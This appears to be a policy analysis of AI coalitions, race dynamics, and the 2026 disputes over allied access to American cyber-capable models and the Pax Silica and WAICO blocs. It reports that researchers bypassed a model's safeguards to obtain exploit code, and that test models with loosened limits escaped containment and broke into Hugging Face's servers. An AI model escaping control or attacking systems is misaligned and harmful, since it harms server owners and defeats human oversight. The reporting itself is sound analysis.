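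Better defences could also give rivals a reason to sabotage the coalition's AI project sooner. The AI tool that finds software flaws in hospitals' systems would also protect the coalition's data centres from the cyberattacks that rivals might use to restrain it. Once those flaws were fixed, missiles might be the rivals' only way to stop the project, so they might act before the fixes were finished. Soviet leaders had a similar fear about Reagan's proposed missile shield. Sharing the fixes with rivals would make their own data centres safer, but it would not restore their ability to stop the coalition's project.

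Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, doubts that threats of sabotage would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Constantly watching for that point would itself be dangerous, because each side could easily misread the other. These objections are convincing for missile strikes but less so for covert sabotage, which a state can begin early and on a small scale, and can deny.

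The political scientist James Fearon questions whether a lead in AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not make it possible to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike. The attacker could never test such a complicated plan in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. Amodei is less sure, and thinks powerful AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches, or that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda with no clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

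Fearon may well be right about the weapons, but Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the same collection that a state might attack because it wrongly feared losing its deterrent. He describes three ways to prevent this: making an attack look unlikely to succeed, threatening punishment, and offering reassurance and rewards. The rewards could include sharing technology. This gives a coalition a reason to offer defensive services even to a rival that will never join, since the rival would then have something to lose by attacking.

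### Would winning the race be worth it?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race for superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Like those who want the United States to race, they assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. Rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Whoever controlled it would have so much power at home that American democracy would probably not survive.

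Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. Suppose two states get 4 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections can help by making each state more confident that the other will hold back. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, which trust would not solve because each does better by racing whatever the other does.

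The argument depends on a lone winner being worse off than a state that had agreed to restraint. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and survive any attack would reject that premise. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to be powerful enough to be worth racing for should also fear losing control of it, but they do not estimate how likely that loss is.

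*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the common claim that an AI pause must go against each state's self-interest. Critics of a pause have pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a route to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control of AI in an arms race, and that a decisive lead could turn international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". If that happened, other states could no longer balance against the leader as Waltz expects, so states that took his theory seriously would have to resist before the leader won.

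Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to superintelligence, so their objection does not apply to a coalition that shares defensive services without trying to reach it first. Amodei's entente is open to the objection because it needs a clear lead. He hopes it could produce an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead, and Katzke and Futerman cite this hope as a reason for China and Russia to fear for their security. Bengio's network is harder to classify. Its rules forbid pursuing dominance, but its laboratories would have to stay ahead of every rogue AI, including any that a rival's laboratory might create. That could require them to advance about as quickly as a racing state.

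A rival would want to check which of these a coalition was doing. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about AI in general. They argue that its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical, and that inspectors could hardly monitor one without learning secrets about the other. These views are compatible if outsiders can detect the training of a very large model but not how the finished model is used.

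Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware or adding watermarks that others can verify. Companies might cooperate to keep their access to government customers. In Jervis's terms, this would help states tell offensive tools from defensive ones. It would help less with tools that find security flaws, because a label on the hardware cannot show whether the owner repaired a flaw or saved it for an attack.

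### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr himself proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also improve their intelligence about AI, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies to withstand AI-related harm. This last part, which he calls resilience, is the most important and includes better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for running essential services when systems fail. He compares resilience to the secure nuclear forces that he credits with keeping the peace in the Cold War.

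The proposal assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could disarm the others, and the main danger would be a growing series of separate harms, such as engineered pathogens or attacks on power grids. Mazarr thinks few of the deliberate attacks would come from great powers. If that is right, defensive services would be more useful, and rivals would have less reason to see them as preparation for conquest.

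Amodei gives the main reason to doubt this assumption. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. A government that followed Mazarr's advice to keep investing might then appear to the other side to be racing, even if both governments only wanted to avoid falling behind. Mazarr concedes that a single dramatic threshold would change the situation, and that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. His plan is still useful if progress is fast, because resilience reduces the harm from rogue agents whoever is ahead. But a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep if one side thought it was about to lose permanently.

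Most of the measures in Mazarr's resilience programme are national. A coalition would extend them to other countries, which would also protect its own members, as sharing software repairs would. Rival states could begin by cooperating against dangers they both fear. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China coordinate against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, which would not require either country to reveal its best models.

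### Siding with the likely winner

Smaller states may not care much about these arguments if they expect someone to build superintelligence anyway. They would then have a strong reason to ally with the country most likely to build it first, hoping for some influence over how it used the technology. As the likely winner became clearer, more of them would join. Schweller calls this the "wave of the future", but in his cases a state that chose badly could usually change sides later. A state that backed the wrong country in AI might have invested too much to switch, and could try to slow the leader down instead.

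MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that states should make a deal before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Most governments would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power more than a 20% chance of all of it. For instance, if the value of power rises with its square root and all of it is worth 1, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. The United States and China could therefore both gain by agreeing in advance to share the benefits and respect each other's sovereignty. The best objection is that the winner would have no reason to keep these promises once superintelligence exists.

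MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing mainly about the two leading powers, but a small ally is in a worse position. It provides chips, votes or data-centre sites while the leading state needs them, but receives its reward only after that state no longer needs its help. Fiammenghi expected a leading state to cut its subsidies for the same reason once no combination of rivals could defeat it. A democratic leading state may not be much more reliable, because if Katzke and Futerman are right about what superintelligence would do to democracy, the people who promised the reward may no longer be in power when it is due.

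Small states might still join, because a doubtful promise from the winner is better than none, especially for a state that could not affect the outcome. The objection applies more strongly to states with leverage, such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If these states supported the leader unconditionally, they would help it reach a position where it no longer needed their support.

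A state with leverage should therefore ask for something the winner could not easily take back. Bengio's network comes closest to offering this, because several countries would have laboratories with similarly powerful AI, and no member could safely ignore the others. The shared off-switch in the open-membership plan would serve a similar purpose if it still worked against a superintelligent system.

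## Allied access to American AI models for cyber defence, 2026

Allied governments had no coalition for shared AI defence to join in 2026. American companies owned the best tools for finding software flaws. A government that wanted these tools had to ask the companies, and from June access also depended on Washington's agreement.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In early April the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. Many also used the model to write fixes and check new programs before release. Anthropic suggested further uses, such as staging mock attacks on a network, detecting intruders and rewriting old programs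 in languages that prevent common memory errors.

Attackers could use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5, which followed in June, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American agencies were testing Mythos for espionage as well as defence, and that in one government test it found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. An allied government could reasonably want the model while worrying about who else had it.

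Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to screened partners. Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. They blocked requests for working attacks, but also ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, and some that were probably harmless. This limited Fable 5's usefulness for serious security work, so governments asked for Mythos.

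On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list that names eight European countries, including France, Germany and Switzerland, along with Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Most of the new partners provided critical infrastructure or maintained widely used software, so a country could be on the list without its government having access to Claude Mythos.

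The European Union's institutions were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos. In May, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had offered the European Commission access to its own cybersecurity model. By then, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to Mythos, according to the news site Cyber Daily. The EU was therefore already dealing with two American suppliers before either had interrupted anyone's service.

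### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

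The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had also learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

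Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. When it repeated the test on weaker models, many found the same flaws, and all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its results are right, the order took Fable 5 away from allies without keeping from China anything it didn't already have. The government had a better case on Mythos 5, which was much more capable of carrying out attacks and had fewer safeguards. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

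The legal basis was new and matters for any state that relies on remote access. The American law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 from which companies concluded that using software over the internet was not an export. The June letter treated such use as an export. It also required a licence for every foreigner in the world, relying on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented and warns that the same reasoning could reach any company that sells AI services online. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled.

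After the US order, some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was left without it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

### Who counted as a trusted partner

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, quotes diplomats on a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

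Lutnick used the same phrase more narrowly in his next letter to Anthropic, on 26 June. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American institutions and their foreign employees. The list included many of the country's largest companies, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained this kind of process kept the best tools from defenders and global partners who needed them.

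The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to the American institutions on the list, but it was still discussing with the government when foreign members of Project Glasswing could have it.

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Two days before the summit, Stanciuc wrote that Washington's control over access to AI gave President Trump unusual leverage, but that the summit's official programme would barely mention such access. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that allies could have every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first.

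ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and by September it had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not give the agency. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

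### Britain loses its early look and gets it back

Britain had been in a better position than the EU because its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. This kind of access lets a government learn what a new model can do before attackers get hold of it, but it doesn't repair anyone's software, as a defensive service would.

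In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) their new models before American officials had reviewed them. It said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Trump also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

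The White House reversed the ban within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeats the Telegraph's report of 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

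| Who lost access | To what | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| American institutions on the government's list | Mythos 5 | Two weeks, from 12 June |
| All users | Fable 5 | Nearly three weeks, from 12 June |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, which Anthropic had promised it | About three months, until September |
| AISI | New models before their release | Up to about three weeks, until October |

Britain may have recovered its access quickly because AISI's tests help American companies find weaknesses in their safeguards. ENISA mainly wanted to use the model, so the United States lost less by making it wait. This fits Snyder's argument that allies who need each other can get firmer promises, but the two kinds of access differ so much that the comparison is only suggestive.

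### OpenAI and NATO

On 17 November OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the work as protection for allied networks. NATO had already used up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) in a month, so the arrangement was more than a trial.

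The access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders it has vetted. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) lists other users, including the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, national agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry, which uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine is not in NATO, so a state could get this protection without joining the alliance.

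ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed about 84 of them (95%). That rate is high, but it covers only the reports that somebody had time to assess. Anthropic had said in June that the main difficulty was now verifying and repairing flaws rather than finding them, and a government with access to a model still needs people to do this.

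CERT Polska, Poland's cybersecurity team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik then released repairs. Any owner of that equipment can install them, including one in Russia. States with no access to the models therefore get this part of the protection free, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory suggests. A government still needs its own access, or a partner's help, to search for flaws in software that only it uses.

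### European efforts at independence

After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to the website The State of AI. Stanciuc reported in July that European allies were building AI for their own defence while demanding access to American models.

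The more specific European plans were mostly for using AI, not training a frontier model. On 29 June Poland proposed to host a NATO centre of excellence for AI, according to ThreatCluster's *NATO Faces Cybersecurity Challenges Amid Rising AI Threats*. Such centres do research and train specialists. In October the British government planned to use frontier AI to protect its own departments and to give businesses more help against AI-enabled attacks. If these plans rely on American models, they will make Europe more dependent on the United States.

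A country whose own engineers run the AI tools may still keep its skills, and could switch to another model more easily if it lost the first. CERT Polska's researchers, for example, directed the search for flaws in the MikroTik software and checked the results on real equipment. The Delian League's paying members, by contrast, lost the ability to fight because Athenians fought for them.

Five months is also too short to test whether Europeans meant what they said about sovereignty. A government that decided in June to fund a frontier model would have had little to show by November, since it would first need chips, electricity and researchers. So the lack of a European equivalent to Mythos by then is weak evidence that they didn't. Their budgets over the next few years will be better evidence.

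### Open models as another source of protection

A state can also protect itself with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 27 July more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build industry support for continued access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). The alliance offers no guarantee to any government, but if its members keep good open models available, a government that fears another order like June's will have a fallback.

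An incident that same month showed how useful such a model can be. AI models that OpenAI was testing with loosened safety limits escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. A defensive coalition would be meant to stop rogue agents like these. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, but the services' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack code. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

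Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, uses the case to argue that verified defenders should have better access to American models. He is an executive at a company that sells AI software to military commands and acknowledges its commercial interest. He also concedes that the safeguards exist because a defender's request can look exactly like an attacker's, and that an intruder could steal a verified defender's login.

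If a US ally downloads a Chinese model, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. But attackers have the same model, it will fall behind newer ones, and a security agency may not trust weights trained in China. The model would probably work better as a backup than as a country's main defence.

### Russia and China

Russian media covered the dispute over AISI as a story about Britain's rank among American partners. Kommersant ran a headline saying that the United States had given way to Britain. The state broadcaster's news site published Куницына (2026), *Британия вернула себе статус привилегированного партнера США в сфере ИИ* ("Britain has regained its status as a privileged US partner in AI"). These headlines reveal little about what the Russian government thought or did, but they present access as a favour that Washington gives and takes away. A rival could easily use that message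 with countries that have no access.

Chinese companies mattered more than anything Beijing said about the American order. They made both Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2, and Hugging Face turned to one of these models when American services would not do the work. The companies released both models too early for the interruptions to have influenced their design, so the models are not evidence that China was balancing against American control of access. But they gave other states an alternative, which makes it harder for the United States to use access as leverage.

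### Did allies balance, bandwagon or hedge?

The European institutions, Britain and NATO did not balance against the United States, which would have meant refusing its models or combining to break its lead. ENISA kept negotiating until it got access to Mythos, Britain lobbied until AISI regained access, and NATO became a heavy user of OpenAI's models. Dependence on American AI seems to have grown after the interruptions in access.

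The events of 2026 do not count strongly against Waltz's balance-of-power theory, because nobody else offered these governments a comparable model with comparable support. Chinese models were an alternative for some work, but a NATO member would hardly build its national defences on them. The evidence against the theory would be stronger if Europe later had a good model of its own and still preferred American ones.

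Walt's theory fits what officials said. Popp spoke of adversaries, and the G7 plan would have helped its members defend themselves against rivals such as China. The allies were irritated with Washington but still regarded hostile states and criminals as the greater danger. However, most of these countries had been American allies for decades, so their requests show only that they stayed on the same side. That is a much weaker test of the theory than an uncommitted state's choice of side would be.

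Bandwagoning describes their behaviour less well. Countries such as Germany and Canada were not joining a side because it had started to win, and the governments that most wanted access often complained about needing it. Schweller would expect satisfied states to support a leading power that defends the existing order. These countries did, but they had done so long before Mythos existed.

Hedging best describes what the allies did, although the hedge was a poor one. Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's communications agency, said that using OpenAI's models would help it "evaluate competing solutions", and ENISA tested models from more than one company. Using more than one supplier protects a government if one company fails or raises its prices, but it protects much less against Washington, which restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in June and again in September. Suppose each of two suppliers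 has a 10% chance of being unavailable in a crisis. If the two risks are independent, both will be unavailable only 1% of the time. But if eight of those ten percentage points come from a government order that stops both companies, adding the second supplier raises reliability (r in the earlier worked example) only from 90% to about 92%.

The interruptions clearly changed what governments said. Their effect on behaviour is harder to establish, because much of the hedging had begun earlier. OpenAI had made its offer to the EU in May, and European talks with Anthropic went back to the spring. Poland made its proposal 17 days after the June order, but may well have been preparing it already. The clearest response to an interruption came from Britain, which lobbied to restore its dependence rather than reduce it. Snyder's account of alliances allows for this, since an ally that fears abandonment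 can draw closer to its partner instead of looking for a substitute.

Some governments also turned to diplomacy. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use his country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, while Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves. France and the Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit, called a United Nations roundtable on the "fair benefit-sharing" of AI in cybersecurity. A government can want safety rules or wider access without wanting to weaken the United States, so Brooks and Wohlforth's objection applies to calling these efforts soft balancing.

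### Access without agreed rules

These events are an imperfect test of how states would respond to a coalition with published terms. In 2026 companies chose their partners, and one government could overrule them by letter. An ally could meet all of Anthropic's security requirements and still lose access because of a dispute about a different version of the model. It had no vote on the decision and no agreed procedure for challenging it. Pax Silica, an American-led group of states, dealt mainly with AI supply chains and provided neither.

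Anthropic asked for a process set out in law, with clear standards based on technical facts. That would make American decisions more predictable, though the United States would still make them. Allies would get a firmer promise from a treaty that required notice before a service stopped, treated their hospitals and power companies like American ones, and let them keep using an older model during a dispute. The United States would give up some freedom to act quickly if a model leaked or a partner passed it to China, and it might reasonably insist on an exception for emergencies. The June order would probably have fallen under that exception at first. The harder question for allies would be how long an emergency could last, since American institutions waited two weeks for Mythos 5 and ENISA waited three months.

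## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 to 2026

Pax Silica is mainly a supply-chain coalition. Its members cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips, data centres and networks that AI needs, but the coalition does not provide defensive AI services. Its growth is therefore better evidence of how states choose between AI blocs than of how they would respond to an offer of shared defence. China launched its own bloc, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2026. By August, the US State Department had drafted a letter to tell other governments they could not belong to both.

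### What Pax Silica's members signed

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The text, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), does not mention China. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", act together against dumping, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology, including frontier models. Because the declaration is not binding, this promise is weaker than any of the allied agreements on missile defence in the 1980s.

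The dependence that worried them was mostly on China. Fortune (2025) reported that China supplied 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets and had put export controls on rare earths. The United States had blocked sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

The United States seems to have picked members for what they could supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (April 2026) lists chip manufacturing in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, engineers in India, and energy and capital in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. The Netherlands would have been an obvious member because of ASML, but it preferred to take part without signing, despite repeated American requests.

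In return, members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products and a chance to invest in joint projects. This was a clear improvement for some of them. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 had put India, Singapore and the UAE in a second tier of countries that Washington meant to keep at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a reversal because it promises access and so far has no licensing requirement. A government that joined for this reason was doing what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit.

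Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which supports the initiative, found few tangible results after the second summit in June 2026. These included a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot project to track cargo through Panama. In December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described the group's $250 million investment fund as a proposal. It put the Panama project at $50 million, which is much more plausible for a pilot than Bean's figure of $50 billion.

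### How many countries joined

Counts of Pax Silica's members differ mainly because the group grew quickly. It had seven signatories in December 2025 and 11 in April 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten more countries joined in the last week of June. In July The Asset counted 24 members, and Italy signed at the end of that month. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 in August. Some totals are higher because they include the European Union, which signed in June, or Taiwan, which takes part without signing.

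A larger group of 35 signed the separate AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026. It commits them to "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, and wider access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Signatories also agreed to explore exporting AI systems together. The statement requires very little of a government, since it mostly expresses shared aims. A state like Bahrain could sign it without joining Pax Silica, so the 35 signatures are weak evidence of alignment with Washington.

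### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, at an annual AI conference in Shanghai (Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)). The proposal did not win formal approval that year. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among them.

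The agreement's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, under the principles of the United Nations Charter. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that a council makes the decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The council can admit non-members as observers. Like Pax Silica, WAICO has not promised anyone protection from cyberattacks or rogue agents. Its practical work is supposed to be mostly training and technical help for poorer countries.

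Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November, when China ratified the agreement, its foreign ministry was referring to 38 founding members (Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026)).

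President Xi Jinping used the launch to promote China's open-weight models as an alternative to American AI. The offer could appeal to governments worried by the American order of June. But it may not last, since Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

### Is WAICO a counter-alliance?

Li made his proposal nearly five months before Pax Silica existed, so WAICO did not begin as a response to it. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, calls WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023.

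However, a counter-alliance can also respond to the country leading another alliance, and the American chip restrictions came before both Chinese proposals. China had good reason to look for partners after losing access to the best chips. It also had ordinary reasons, such as finding customers for its AI companies and gaining influence over international rules. Brooks and Wohlforth would want evidence that American power caused the proposals before calling them balancing, and the dates alone are not enough to show that.

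Pax Silica may still have influenced how WAICO developed. China failed to get its proposal approved in 2025 but had 29 signatures a year later, three weeks after the second Pax Silica summit. Some governments may have become more interested in an alternative after seeing the American group expand. But the signing coincided with China's annual conference, and another year of negotiation could have produced the same result. WAICO seems most likely to have been an independent project that became more of a rival as Pax Silica grew.

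WAICO also requires much less of its members than a military counter-alliance would. The Soviet Union stopped Poland and Czechoslovakia from accepting Marshall aid, but China is not known to have objected to a founding member of WAICO already belonging to Pax Silica. The United States, however, considered making its partners choose sides in 2026.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in the last week of June 2026, becoming its first Central Asian member, and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. In mid-August Reuters described an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the draft, quoted in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a country could not belong to Pax Silica and also to "duplicative initiatives" that expected things of it at odds with what Washington expected. The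 draft does not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". China's embassy replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology.

Kazakhstan's government has long followed what it calls a multi-vector foreign policy, which means keeping useful relations with competing powers. The country borders China and Russia, so it cannot easily ignore either, but it also has minerals to sell to the United States. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Uranium could help power data centres, and Kazakhstan also produces metals such as copper, titanium and beryllium.

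Kazakhstan also gets its AI from both sides. It launched its national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI, and its teachers use OpenAI's products. Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, argues that the government offers Washington a platform for promoting American-backed rules on safe AI, and offers Beijing its presence in a new institution. On 6 November Kazakhstan hosted an international meeting on AI security, which fits Alekeyev's view that it wants to help write rules while other countries build the technology. His article is an opinion piece in a Kazakh newspaper and may make the policy sound more deliberate than it was.

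When Alekeyev wrote on 9 November, the State Department had not sent the letter, and Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups. The government had not commented publicly on the draft. By early December, no reports had emerged that Washington had sent the letter or that any state had left either group.

It made sense for Kazakhstan to wait while the letter remained unsent. Suppose that Pax Silica is worth 30 to Kazakhstan and WAICO is worth 20. If Kazakhstan leaves WAICO now, it has 30. If it stays in both, it has 50 unless Washington enforces the rule, in which case it can leave WAICO and still have 30. Waiting leaves it worse off only if Washington punishes the delay. With a penalty of 10, leaving early would make sense only if Kazakhstan thought enforcement was more than about 67% likely.

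Washington also has reasons to hesitate before expelling Kazakhstan. If it did, it could still buy Kazakh uranium, but it would have less influence over new mines and processing plants. Expulsion would also show other governments that joining Pax Silica limits their dealings with China, and some might then stay out. The Times of Central Asia suggests a narrower test of whether Kazakhstan's commitments in WAICO conflict with particular Pax Silica projects. Giving Chinese engineers access to a data centre full of American chips probably would conflict, while a training course in Shanghai probably would not.

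Kazakhstan is the clearest case of hedging in either group. Sweden did something similar when it took Marshall aid and stayed out of NATO, but it never joined an organisation led by Moscow. Singapore might become a second case. Its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that Singapore had an invitation to WAICO and would consider it alongside its wider relations with China. It added that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had no common position on either group.

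### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. All ten had joined Pax Silica by February, before it expanded rapidly. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days, but Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December.

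Under the declaration, members agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from theft, disruption and hostile control. The technologies include chip designs and the knowledge needed to manufacture chips, and the infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications. Members plan five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the declaration's term for the coming generation of AI.

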